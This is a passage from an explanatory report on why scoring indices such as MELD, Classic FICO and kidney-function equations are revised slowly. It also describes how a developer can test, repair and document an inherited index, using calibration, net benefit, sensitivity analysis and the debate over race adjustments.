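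Owners of other indices have less data to check them against. Few patients ever have their GFR measured directly, the heat index has no outcome built into it, and no register can show what healthy lungs would be like in a fairer world. Evidence also builds up slowly for a children's liver score, because American surgeons transplanted livers into only 572 children in 2024, compared with 10,886 adults. That may partly explain why PELD took 21 years to be revised.

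Besides records, a revision also requires somebody to review the results who has the power to act on them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac know which of their loans default, yet they kept Classic FICO for decades. In Britain, the national transplant service, NHSBT, reduced one factor in its liver-offering scheme, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero in May 2023 after discussions in its monitoring committee.

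### Laws, prices and old data

When a rule names a specific version of an index, that version can stay in use after its developers have abandoned it, as has happened with race-specific lung values in the cotton dust standard. OPTN's policy also specifies an exact formula, down to the coefficients, but this hasn't slowed the network much because it can rewrite both the policy and the formula. Such rules are the greatest obstacle to revision when the people who maintain an index can't amend them.

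A second difficulty is that changing a score changes what people pay. This can't fully explain why Classic FICO was slow to be replaced, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac changed their fee table in October 2026 to treat two different scores alike. The need for comparable past data seems to have mattered more. FICO 10T's formula is secret, so investors couldn't calculate what a borrower in 2014 would have scored on it and had to wait for FICO to release the figures.

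Recalculating old scores causes little delay when the formula is public and its inputs survive. Anyone can recalculate the heat index for 1995 from the recorded temperature and humidity. OPTN could recalculate its patients' scores from blood tests once hospitals had added albumin results, and it had no reason to rescore patients who had already received a liver. The Cockcroft–Gault kidney equation is a harder case because its original blood samples are gone.

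### Profit from the old version

Profit explains less of the difference than one might expect. FICO earns money from Classic FICO, but it also sells the successor and has campaigned for it, so it has at least as much interest in keeping out VantageScore as in preserving Classic FICO. Body mass index and the heat index are among the slowest to change, though nobody collects a fee for either.

Users of an index may gain from an old version even if they don't own the index. Owens Corning hoped to benefit from race-specific lung criteria, and an insurer saves money when a cutoff excludes patients from an expensive drug. These cases don't show how much such users delayed revision and how much they just took advantage of a standard that others had neglected.

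A correction also meets less resistance when nobody visibly loses by it. MELD 3.0 moved women up the waiting list relative to men, but men's transplant rate still rose by 18% in its first year because the supply of livers was growing. Not everyone affected by the kidney remedy and the new lung equations was protected from loss in this way, and white veterans stood to lose disability pay.

### The case for stability

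After every revision, an index's new scores can't be compared directly with its old ones. Plasencia reports that the median score at transplant fell from 29 to 28 for women and stayed at 27 for men. The new formula adds 1.33 points to a woman's score whatever her blood tests show, so the drop doesn't mean that women were getting livers at an earlier stage of illness. Comparing the two years properly would require recalculating both years' scores with one formula.

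Revising an index also changes the meaning of scores that users have learned to interpret. Kamath and Kim advise against the shunt procedure for patients with a MELD score above about 24, unless they are transplant candidates. The woman in the example scored 22.6 on the original formula and scores 26.5 on MELD 3.0. A doctor who applies the old cutoff to the new score would refuse her the shunt, although her health hasn't changed. Surgeons who learned their lung function cutoffs from race-adjusted results face the same problem.

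A fixed formula also protects against manipulation. Before 2002, a patient's category depended partly on a doctor's judgement of symptoms such as confusion, while MELD uses only laboratory results. Much of this protection comes from the objective inputs, which a revision can keep. But revising the coefficients encourages lobbying, as the rival studies from FICO and VantageScore show.

People can still work around a formula that never changes. According to Kwong and colleagues, 18.3% of adults on the liver list in 2024 had exception points. Scores also depend on when patients are tested. Minutes from August 2025 record a plan to require new results only every 14 days from patients with a score of 25 or more (OPTN, 2025). One committee member objected that a recovering patient would keep an old, higher score.

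These drawbacks are a good reason not to refit an index for every small gain, but the case for stability is much weaker when the errors affect the same people year after year. Before MELD 3.0, the formula's errors were not spread evenly over all patients. If they had been, an increase of 0.007 in the C statistic would hardly have justified the revision.

### Cases chosen because they failed

The comparison includes only indices in which someone found a fault and wrote about it. It would leave out an index that its owner quietly corrected within a year, or one that has worked well since 1980. The table therefore can't show how often old indices are wrong or how long a typical correction takes.

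The 55 medical calculators that Ocampo Osorio and colleagues audited are a fairer sample, because the benchmark's makers chose them for popularity. A guideline had replaced four of them, and the auditors raised no concern about 39. This sample has its own bias, because a formula that doctors stopped using after it was replaced would no longer be popular enough to include.

A few cases can still disprove a general claim. The heat index shows that having a single owner doesn't guarantee prompt revision, and body mass index shows that an index can persist without an owner who profits from it. But a few cases aren't enough to determine how much each cause contributes. Classic FICO had a private owner, a price table and a secret formula that investors' models depended on, while MELD had none of these. Any one of those differences, or several together, could explain why one was revised faster than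 the other.

Comparisons within a case are more informative because they hold more constant. The kidney equation changed faster on the transplant list than in laboratories, which supports the view that central control speeds adoption. The adult and child liver scores suggest that something besides central control determines when a revision begins, perhaps the number of patients or the attention they receive. Each conclusion relies on only one comparison.

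## How to test an inherited index before building on it

A developer who takes over an old index may find that nobody has tested it on anyone but its derivation population. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* puts the share of clinical prediction models that researchers test on outside data at only about 14% in 2025. *Nonparametric Bounds for Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Treatment Rules* (2025) adds that many risk scores in use have no proper evaluation as guides to decisions. The developer then has to do the testing, and a workable order is:

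1. List every index in the system, including those inside training labels, answer keys and tools.
2. Find out which version of the formula each one uses and whose data it came from.
3. Write down what the index should measure and which decision depends on it.
4. Compare it with a reference standard among the people the system will serve, overall and by group.
5. Look for inputs outside the range of the original data.
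6. Count who crosses the cutoff under plausible alternatives.
7. Trace the downstream uses.
8. Set a date for the next test.

Comparing the index with a reference standard is the most expensive step and raises the hardest problems. Most of the other steps need no new outcome data.

### Finding the formula

Coefficients are better search terms than names, because a column called "eGFR" may hold the result of any of several equations. Searching the code for 1.159 will usually find the 2009 kidney equation, and searching for 42.379 will find the heat index polynomial, whatever the programmer called the function.

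If the code is closed, a few test inputs can identify which version of an index it uses. The MDRD, 2009 and 2021 kidney equations all give different results for a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL. Rerunning the case with race recorded as Black shows whether the equation applies a race multiplier. Testing a language model takes thousands of such prompts because its answers vary.

Indices are easier to overlook in labels. A column that reads "kidney disease: yes/no" may be an estimated GFR with a cutoff applied, so the developer has to ask how each label was produced. The developer also has to check dates, because hospital records from 2018 to 2024 may mix results from two kidney equations in one column.

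### Stating the construct and the decision

Coston and colleagues suggest starting with an imaginary oracle that can answer any question about the future. For a child-welfare hotline, the question might be whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The developer then compares that question with what the records contain. The records show whether someone reported the family again, but people also report families where there is no harm, and they report poor families and families of colour more often than other families at the same risk. The records also show whether the authorities removed the child from home, but only for families they investigated.

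Coston and colleagues also ask what evidence links each input to the outcome, how the people and period in the data differ from those the system will be used for, and what the algorithm adds to the information staff already have. They want written answers instead of ticked boxes, because checklists tend to be written on the assumption that the system will go ahead. The questions are a draft that they had not yet tried out with practitioners.

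For the invented fall index, the oracle question is whether this person will have a serious fall in the next year if no nurse visits. The condition "if no nurse visits" is easy to leave out, but *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains why it matters with a causal diagram. The diagram contains the recorded inputs X, the information Z that only the human decision-maker has, the decision D, the outcome of interest Y\* and the recorded outcome Y. X and Z influence the decision, which may change both outcomes. The paper uses the diagram to identify five sources of bias.

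| Source of bias | How it arises | In the fall index |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Y differs from Y\* | Hospital admissions miss people who break a wrist and stay at home |
| Intervention effects | D changes the outcome | Nurses' visits prevent falls among high scorers |
| Selective labels | Y exists only after one of the possible decisions | Nurses record minor falls only for people they visit |
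| Selection bias | X or Z shaped past decisions, so the outcome data over-represent some groups | Nurses mostly visited districts near the clinic |
| Confounding | Z influenced both D and the outcome | A doctor saw that a patient was unsteady and asked for a visit, but wrote nothing down |

An effective intervention can make an accurate index look inaccurate. Suppose people who score above a cutoff of 0.30 on a fall-risk index get visits, and the visits prevent a third of falls. Of the people who score 0.36, 36% would fall without visits, but the records show that only 24% do. A developer who doesn't account for the visits will conclude that the index overestimates risk and reduce these scores to 0.24. That is below the cutoff, so these people will lose the visits that were protecting them.

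Guerdan and colleagues also separate two models that developers often treat as one. A measurement model relates the recorded outcome to the outcome of interest, and a prediction model predicts the recorded outcome from the inputs. Checking accuracy on held-out records tests only the prediction model, so a model could predict patients' costs well and still be a poor measure of their needs.

### Calibration in each group

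With a usable reference standard, the developer can check calibration. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the usual equation, in which p is the risk that the index predicts:

ln(observed odds) = α + β × ln(p / (1 − p))

A perfectly calibrated index has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. Analysts often estimate α with β fixed at 1. A negative α then means the index overestimates risk on the whole, and a positive α means it underestimates risk. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. The coronary artery model that overestimated risk in Innsbruck had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, according to Van Calster and colleagues. Since e^−1.04 is 0.35, patients' odds of having the disease were roughly a third of what the model predicted.

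The developer should fit the equation to everyone and then to each group. Take an invented index that predicts a disease, where doctors offer a preventive drug at a predicted risk of 10% or more. Among people with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% of group A develop the disease and 16% of group B do. On the log-odds scale the difference is:

ln(0.16/0.84) − ln(0.10/0.90) = −1.658 + 2.197 = 0.539

If the same shift applies at every score, group B has α = 0.539 and β = 1, and its true odds are always e^0.539, or 1.71, times the predicted odds. To find the index value at which group B's true risk is 10%, subtract the shift from the log odds of 10%:

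−2.197 − 0.539 = −2.736, which corresponds to a risk of 6.1%

Members of group B who score between 6.1% and 10% therefore have true risks between 10% and 16%. They do not get the drug, although members of group A with the same true risks do. The table shows 1,000 members of group B.

| Index value | People | True risk | Will become ill | Drug at a cutoff of 10% | Drug at a cutoff of 6.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
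| 4% | 600 | 6.7% | 40 | No | No |
| 8% | 200 | 13.0% | 26 | No | Yes |
| 20% | 200 | 30.0% | 60 | Yes | Yes |

The shared cutoff misses the 200 people in the middle row. Of these, 26 will become ill, about a fifth of all the cases in the group.

Group B's slope is exactly 1 even though the index is wrong at every score, so the slope alone is not a test of calibration. Stevens and Poppe make this point in an abstract for the 2018 symposium *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*. Of 40 recent papers that reported a calibration slope, 30 interpreted it as a measure of calibration. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model*, a test of a hospital triage tool in Kenya, rated calibration as good whenever the slope was 0.7 or more, a rule Group B would pass. The study also used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which Van Calster and colleagues advise against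 because it has little statistical power and its p-value doesn't show what kind of error an index makes.

The 6.1% figure holds only if the shift is constant. If group B's slope were 0.63 and its risk at a score of 10% were still 16%, its true risk would reach 10% at a score of about 4.5%. A developer therefore needs the whole calibration curve for each group, or at least the part around the cutoff. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise curve. With less data, they consider it defensible to estimate only the intercept and slope. If the 16% figure came from 100 people, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 25%. With 1,000 people, the range would narrow to about 14% to 18%.

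### Noise that differs between groups

An index can be calibrated in two groups and still serve one of them badly, as can happen when one group has thin credit files. Suppose groups C and D each contain 500 people with a true risk of 2% and 500 with a true risk of 14%. Group C's records are good enough to distinguish the two risk levels, but group D's aren't, so everyone in group D scores 8%. Both sets of scores are calibrated. At a cutoff of 10%, though, the index selects the high-risk half of group C, which includes 70 of the group's 80 future cases, and nobody in group D.

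The AUC for each group, 0.70 for C and 0.5 for D, shows this problem, as does a plot of the scores of people who did and didn't become ill. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which reviews 32 measures, recommends reporting both, along with a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness.

A formula that treats noisy measurements as exact can produce scores that are too spread out, which gives a calibration slope below 1. If care homes log every fall while people who live alone forget some and misdate others, a formula fitted to care-home residents will have this problem when it scores people who live alone. The developer can estimate the noise directly by measuring some people in each group twice within a short time. If the errors are independent, the error variance is half the variance of the difference between the two readings.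 Repeated readings can't reveal an error that is the same each time, such as when a laboratory test always reads high. Van Calster and colleagues warn that this kind of error also disturbs calibration if it differs between settings.

### Net benefit at the cutoff

Calibration and AUC don't show whether an error matters for the decision. Net benefit does, by counting correct and mistaken treatments on one scale:

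net benefit = (TP − FP × c / (1 − c)) / N

TP is the number of people treated who would have become ill, FP is the number treated who would have stayed well, N is the number of people in the group, and c is the true risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If c is 10%, the weight on FP is 1/9, so treating nine people unnecessarily cancels the benefit of treating one who needed it.

For group B, the shared cutoff gives a net benefit of (60 − 140/9) / 1,000, or 44 per 1,000. Treating people with an index value of 6.1% or more gives (86 − 314/9) / 1,000, or 51 per 1,000. Treating all of group B would give only 29 per 1,000. In the first two calculations c stays at 10%, because the miscalibration changes the actual risk that an index value corresponds to, not the risk at which the drug is worth taking. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* cites a real index that failed this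 test, the Framingham heart score, which had no net benefit at the treatment cutoff then used in Britain.

Plain net benefit can mislead when someone compares groups. If nobody gets treatment, it is zero in every group, although the group with more disease is worse off. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add a term for how common the disease is:

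subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

Here π is the share of the group that would become ill without treatment, and λ is the proportion by which treatment reduces that risk. A value of 1 means the disease places no burden on the group.

The test used data from 477,558 UK Biobank volunteers and a model that refers people to a diabetes prevention programme if their five-year risk is 15% or more. Without the programme, the measure is 9,380 per 10,000 for Asian participants and 9,801 for white participants. A model that includes ethnicity raises these figures to 9,435 and 9,808. If ethnicity is left out, the model underestimates Asian participants' risk, and the group loses 32 of the 55 points it would have gained. Enrolling a random 5% of people would narrow the gap by 25 points, but only by making both groups worse off. A developer who looks only at the gap could mistake that for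 an improvement.

The calculation assumes the programme works equally well for everyone, with λ at 0.58. Only 2.1% of participants were Asian, but the confidence interval for the 32-point loss (16 to 49) excludes zero.

### When the reference standard is missing or biased

All of these checks need outcome data, which is often expensive to collect or exists only for some people. A lender never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and few patients have their kidney function measured directly.

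Testing an index only on people whose outcomes are known can hide differences between groups. Coston and colleagues describe a study of consumer loans in which disparities were much smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. In data on police stops in New York, error rates were equal across groups among the people officers stopped, but not among all city residents.

A developer can at least calculate how much the missing outcomes could change the answer. Suppose 200 applicants have a predicted default risk of 10%. The lender approves 150 of them, and 12 (8%) default. If none of the other 50 would have defaulted, the true rate for all 200 is 6%. If all of them would have, it is 31%. That range is too wide to be useful, but a reasonable assumption narrows it. If the rejected applicants are at least as risky as the approved ones but no more than twice as risky, the rate is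 between 8% and 10%. The developer can then state that assumption openly and debate it. *Nonparametric Bounds for Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Treatment Rules* applies similar reasoning to the value of treating patients based on a risk score.

Narrowing the range further requires new information. If the records contain everything that influenced the lender's decisions, statisticians can reweight the approved applicants to resemble the whole pool. That condition rarely holds when a loan officer has met the applicant. Another approach uses something that changed decisions without affecting repayment, such as the bank examinations in Blattner and Nelson's mortgage study.

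The most reliable solution is to collect outcomes for a random sample of the people whose outcomes are missing. A lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants just below the cutoff, and a hospital could pay for direct kidney measurements in a few hundred patients. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how to allocate a limited budget by ranking the missing outcomes on how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost. Random sampling has ethical limits, since it would be wrong to withhold an urgent child-protection investigation to improve a data set.

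If outcome data exist but may be biased, the developer can calculate how large the bias would have to be to overturn the result. In the worked example, suppose doctors find every case in group B but miss some in group A. They would have to miss 37.5% of group A's cases for the true risks to be equal, at 16% in both groups. Someone who knows the clinics can judge whether that is plausible.

Guerdan and colleagues also recommend checking an index against several imperfect outcomes. The Allegheny child-welfare score, for example, predicts which children the county will remove from home. Researchers found that it also identified children who later went to hospital with injuries, an outcome that social workers don't decide. Such agreement is reassuring only if the outcomes have different flaws. A simulation with artificial data doesn't need real outcomes, but it tests the index only against errors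 that the developer thought to include.

### Testing whether the index predicts the wrong thing

An index may predict its recorded outcome well mainly because it identifies something else, such as age or race. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this worry into a statistical test:

1. Choose one or more acceptable outcomes and one that the score should not be predicting.
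2. On separate data, convert the score into a probability for each outcome, using a logistic regression.
3. Calculate the error of each probability for each person. One choice is log loss, which is −ln of the probability given to what actually happened.
4. Test whether the errors are larger for the unwanted outcome than for the acceptable ones. With a single acceptable outcome, the test compares the two errors person by person. With several, it ranks them for each person and checks the average rank against random reshuffling.

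If the errors are significantly larger for the unwanted outcome, the score passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small to show a real difference. A developer who tests several scores or unwanted outcomes has to use a stricter significance level.

Coston applied the test to a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades will be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people, but did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted for 91%. A version trained to hide race didn't pass either, although it would have passed without the conversion in step 2.

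The figure of 91% is less alarming than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. A score with no information about race would give everyone a 93% chance of being white, so the log loss for each white person would be only 0.07, compared with 0.69 for a coin-flip forecast of above-median grades. Race would therefore have a lower log loss than first-year grades for 93% of people, even if the score revealed nothing about race. Coston intends the conversion in step 2 to remove the effect of how common each outcome is, but it doesn't remove this part. A developer could correct for it by comparing each error with the error of a forecast that gives everyone the average rate.

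The AUC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, supports Coston's concern. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, so the model separated white from non-white students better than it separated strong students from weak ones. Some non-white applicants were missing from the data, so the exact figure is uncertain.

For COMPAS, the courtroom risk score, Coston compared re-arrest within two years with being under 25 and with being Black. The score didn't pass for age, with a p-value near 1, and narrowly missed passing for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Defendants under 25 are a minority in these data, so the result for age has the same weakness as the law school result for race. Passing would not have shown much either, because re-arrest is a doubtful measure of crime.

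### Inputs outside the original range

Checking for unfamiliar inputs starts with the minimum and maximum of each input, but combinations matter too. At Midway airport in 1995, neither 100°F nor 55% humidity was unusual by itself, but the combination was outside the range that Steadman's model covered.

If the original records survive, a "membership model" can compare the index's derivation sample with the new one. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* describes one, a logistic regression that predicts from a person's inputs and outcome which sample they belong to. A C statistic near 0.5 means the model distinguishes the samples no better than chance. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* interprets this figure alongside the index's performance. If the index still ranks people well when the samples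 are easy to tell apart, there is some evidence that it will work in other populations. A good result on nearly identical samples shows only that the index works again on similar people.

For many old indices, only a table of averages and ranges remains from the original data. The developer can then count how many new people fall outside the published ranges and test calibration separately for them. A simple membership model can also miss unusual combinations of characteristics unless it includes terms for them.

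### Changing the weights and counting who moves

The OECD handbook recommends testing an index by varying the choices behind it. Its example is the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators such as patents, internet use and schooling. A computer repeatedly made these choices at random, including the weighting method, which of 20 experts supplied the weights and whether to leave out an indicator, and re-ranked 23 countries each time. On average, a country moved almost three places from its published rank. The choice between adding and multiplying the indicators mattered most. With equal weights, South Korea ranked 5th when the indicators were added and 16th when they were multiplied.

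To find out which choices cause the movement, the handbook divides up the variance of the result Y:

Sᵢ = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / V(Y)

Sᵢ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone agreed on choice Xᵢ. The total effect also includes interactions between that choice and the others. The table gives both measures for a version with 72 countries instead of 23, in which the developers have already agreed to add the indicators.

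| Choice | Share on its own | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| How to fill in missing data | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| How to put indicators on one scale | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Which indicator to leave out | 0.135 | 0.214 |
| Weighting method | 0.212 | 0.623 |
| Which expert to ask | 0.202 | 0.592 |

More work on the missing data would therefore hardly change these rankings, while agreement on the weights would settle many of them. The total effects add up to more than 1 because each interaction is counted once for every choice involved in it.

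For an index fitted to data, the developer can draw coefficients from within their margins of error instead of asking experts for values. In the fall index, a 75-year-old with two falls gets a visit if the coefficient for falls is at least 0.075, and the neighbour with one fall gets a visit if it is at least 0.15. The published value is 0.10, so if its margin of error runs from 0.08 to 0.12, neither decision changes within that range. According to the handbook, though, stable results don't make an index sensible.

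The developer should then count how many people in each group cross the cutoff in each direction under each plausible formula. Totals can hide many of these crossings, as they did when researchers compared BMI with the new definition of clinical obesity.

When capacity is limited, treating more people in one group means treating fewer in another. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined lung cancer screening in which at most 3% of people could be scanned. Across the best combinations of cutoffs, the overall benefit varied by only 0.8 per 10,000, while the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. A developer who reports only the overall figure would conclude that the choice of cutoffs hardly matters.

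### Downstream uses and the next test

Access logs, data contracts and a search for the column name will identify many of the teams that use an index, but not those that work from an exported copy. For each model found, the developer can run the same records with the current index and then with a corrected one, and compare both sets of forecasts with what happened. This would reveal any model that has adapted to the old index's errors, like the hypothetical hospital model for planning beds.

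How soon the next test can be run depends on how quickly outcomes accumulate in the smallest group that matters. If a clinic sees 400 members of group B a year and 12.6% become ill, it will record about 50 cases a year and need four years to reach 200. It can check the intercept sooner, since that takes fewer cases. If the outcome takes two years to appear, even the newest test covers people scored two years earlier.

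Events such as a new laboratory method, a new treatment or a change in who gets referred should trigger a test before that date. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of European fertility clinics, which over ten years began to transfer fewer embryos at a time and freeze more of them. Changes like these can make actual success rates differ from an older formula's predictions, even if the patients are the same.

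## Choosing a repair and recording it

When an index fails a test, its owner can change the cutoff, the formula, the inputs or the construct, or stop using the index for some people. The choice depends on the fault, because a repair that fixes one fault can leave another in place.

| Repair | Fault it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cutoff | The index is accurate, but treatments, prices or capacity have changed | Anyone who knows the old cutoff has to relearn it |
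| Recalibrate by group | The index is off by a known amount in one group | The system has to record group membership and use it, which some laws forbid |
| Drop a variable | The variable adds no valid information, or the decision shouldn't depend on it | Errors may move from one group to another |
| Refit | The coefficients come from old or narrow data | New outcome data, and a break between old and new scores |
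| Add a better measurement | The inputs lack information about the person | Money, delay and unequal access to the test |
| Replace the construct | The index predicts the wrong thing | New labels, new cutoffs and new models downstream |
| Decline to decide | The inputs are out of range or the record is too thin | Somebody else has to make the decision |

Moving a cutoff and recalibrating can produce the same decision. In the invented disease index, group B's true odds of illness are 1.71 times the predicted odds. A clinic could offer group B the drug from an index value of 6.1% instead of 10%. Or it could keep the 10% cutoff and correct the index for group B:

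ln(corrected odds) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + 0.539

Recalibration raises an index value of 8% to 13%. The patient gets the drug whether the clinic recalibrates the index or moves its cutoff. But if the clinic only moves its cutoff, a hospital that uses the same index to plan its beds still works with 8%. Recalibration is therefore better when several teams use the index.

Refitting the index without a group variable may not help these patients. Suppose group B makes up 30% of the people who score 8%. The refitted index would give everyone at that score the average true risk, 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 13% = 9.5%, and nobody would get the drug. If group B made up half of them, the average would be 10.5% and everyone would get the drug, including members of group A whose true risk is 8%. Deleting a variable without refitting takes even less work but is usually less accurate, because the other coefficients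 were chosen with that variable in the index.

A better measurement can narrow the gap between groups and improve estimates for individuals. To limit the cost, a clinic can give the test only to people near the cutoff. If a test costs $30, testing 10,000 patients costs $300,000, while testing only the 1,500 whose index value is between 5% and 15% costs $45,000. The range must be wide enough to cover the group with the largest error. A range starting at 8% would miss members of group B who score 7% but have a true risk of about 11%.

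Changing the coefficients cannot fix an index that predicts the wrong thing. One health-care model predicted costs instead of needs, and Obermeyer's team calculated that removing its racial disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 18% to 46.5%.

A system can decline to decide when its formula has no valid answer, as with the heat index polynomial in very humid heat. This protects people only if someone has planned what happens next. For example, if a lender's software rejects every application without a score, a missing score has the same effect as a low one.

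### The dispute over race terms

Doctors and economists disagree most about repairs that add or remove race. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, list 13 medical tools that adjust for race and argue that such adjustments may direct attention and resources towards white patients. One tool estimates the risk that a patient with heart failure will die in hospital. It adds three points for anyone who isn't Black, so a Black patient appears to be at lower risk than a white patient with the same results, and may be less likely to see a specialist.

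This argument depends on the direction of the adjustment and on what the score is for. If high scores bring care, wrongly lowering a group's predicted risk takes care away from its members, while raising it can bring them more. Vyas and colleagues allow for this by asking doctors to judge whether a correction would relieve inequities or worsen them. They present the formulas and the direction in which each race term moves the result, but they don't count the patients who lost care because of these terms.

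Manski argues in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* that ignoring race makes decisions worse for patients of every race, because doctors can predict risk better when they know more about a patient. In an invented example, two groups of 500 people look identical to a race-free formula, but 6% of one group and 14% of the other will become ill. A drug is worth taking at a risk of 8% or more, so the harm of one unnecessary treatment equals 0.08/0.92, or 0.087, of the benefit of a necessary one.

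| | Will become ill | Net benefit of treating everyone in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk group | 30 | 30 − 470 × 0.087 = −10.9 |
| Higher-risk group | 70 | 70 − 430 × 0.087 = 32.6 |

A race-free formula gives all 1,000 people a risk of 10%, so the doctor treats everyone, and the total benefit is 21.7. With a formula that includes race, the doctor treats only the higher-risk group, and the benefit rises to 32.6. The lower-risk group avoids a drug that would do it more harm than good, and the higher-risk group loses nothing. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani make a similar case in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* by adding up the benefits to all patients.

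The conclusion follows only if the predictions are right about the outcome that matters. Adding race to the health-care cost model would have improved its predictions of cost, but the model would have selected even fewer Black patients, because they had lower costs for the same needs. The example also assumes there is enough of the drug for everyone, whereas on a transplant list, a more accurate estimate for one patient can move another down.

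The theory also doesn't show how large the gain is. Madison Coots and colleagues estimated it for US adults, for diseases including heart disease and breast cancer. HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024) reports that the benefit of including race was smaller than expected, partly because most people got the same decision either way. People whose decision changes also tend to be near the cutoff, where a mistake does the least harm. With a cutoff of 8%, failing to treat someone whose risk is 9% loses 0.09 − 0.91 × 0.087, or 0.011. Failing to treat someone at 30% loses 0.239, about 22 times as much.

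Even when the average loss is small, one group's loss can be substantial. In the UK Biobank test of a diabetes prevention programme, leaving out ethnicity reduced Asian participants' gain by more than half.

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) give a different reason to include race: the other inputs may be less reliable for one group. They studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the Southern Community Cohort Study. Doctors use family history of cancer to predict risk, but this history was recorded less reliably for Black participants and predicted cancer less well for them. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

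To see how this works, suppose 20% of people in each group have a family history. Their cancer risk is 8%, and everyone else's is 2%. White patients' records are complete, but Black patients' records show only half of the family histories. Among 1,000 Black patients, 900 have no recorded history, and 24 of them will develop cancer (8 of the 100 with an unrecorded history and 16 of the other 800). Their risk is 2.7%, while a white patient with no recorded history has a risk of 2%. A model can express this as

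ln(odds) = a + b × history + c × Black + d × history × Black

Here c is 0.29 and d is −0.29, so the adjustment applies only to Black patients with no recorded history.

If the screening cutoff is 2.5%, the race term gets all 900 of these patients screened. With equal numbers of Black and white patients, a model without the term would give everyone with no recorded history a risk of 2.4% and screen none of them, missing 24 of the 32 cancers among the 1,000 Black patients. But 800 of the 900 have a true risk of only 2%, and asking all 900 about their relatives would identify the 100 who need screening. The race term corrects the group's average risk but can't recover the missing family histories, so it works best as a temporary repair while someone improves the records. It also relies on cancers being recorded equally well in both groups.

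Kennedy's *Omitting Race, Ethnicity from Risk Models May Lead to Health Disparities* describes a study with a similar warning about predicting the return of colorectal cancer. But including race has a practical drawback. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor who supports the new race-neutral heart-risk guidelines describes having to guess or ask each patient's race before the old calculator would give a result.

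*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, by Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, presents the work of a 14-expert panel that treated the type of decision as central. It distinguishes a choice that a doctor and patient make together from the rationing of scarce care. Manski's case is strongest for shared decisions, provided the outcome data are sound. The objection from Vyas and colleagues is strongest when the score is used for rationing and the race term lowers a disadvantaged group's priority. A developer should therefore fit the model with and without the race term and compare the resulting decisions as well as the accuracy.

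### Compensation for past decisions

Correcting an index changes only later decisions. People harmed by the old version have a good claim to a remedy if the corrected index would have changed the decision about them and the institution can still restore or pay for what they lost. It shouldn't matter whether anyone was careless, because the institution applied the index and can usually put things right more easily than the person can. The American transplant network followed this approach when it gave back waiting time without asking who was at fault.

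A borrower who paid a $1,500 fee because of a scoring error can get that money back, but medical losses are harder to assign to individuals. In the invented disease index, the shared cutoff denied the drug to 200 members of group B, of whom 26 became ill. If the drug prevents a third of cases, about 9 of the 26 would have stayed well, but nobody can tell which 9. If compensation required proof of individual harm, none of them would receive it. Paying all 26 a third of their loss would cost about as much as paying those 9 in full. The clinic should also offer the drug to the other 174, who may still benefit from it.

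Compensation is harder to justify when it would disadvantage other people. A lender can pay a refund from its own funds, but giving someone extra priority on a waiting list may delay another person who had no part in the error. An institution also should not reopen every decision that a new formula would change. Any two formulas will give different results for some people by chance, so the case for reopening decisions is strongest when the old index was wrong in the same way for a whole group.

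To find the people affected, an institution needs each person's original inputs with their dates, the version of the formula, the cutoff and the decision. A stored score can sometimes replace the inputs. If the record shows that a kidney estimate of 20.8 came from the 2009 equation with its multiplier, dividing by 1.159 removes the multiplier and gives 17.9. But an institution can't work out the inputs to a credit score from the score alone. Institutions also have to keep records for as long as the harm can last, and one transplant candidate's waiting-time credit went back 21 years. If the institution failed to keep the evidence, a standard payment is fairer than rejecting the claim.

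### What to record

Much of this information belongs in a version record, which a developer can write in an afternoon. The example below is for a hospital that uses the 2021 kidney equation. The owner, users and review date are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | CKD-EPI creatinine equation, 2021, LOINC code 98979-8 |
| Formula | Every constant, with creatinine in mg/dL |
| Source | The CKD-EPI group's 2021 paper |
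| Derivation population | 8,254 people in ten studies, 31.5% Black and about 1% Asian |
| Reference standard | Measured GFR |
| Cutoffs | 20 for the transplant list, 30 for referral, 60 for diagnosis |
| Known failures | Median 3.6 too low for Black patients and 3.9 too high for others in the group's test data; too high after muscle loss |
| Test case | Man of 55, creatinine 3.6, result 19.1 |
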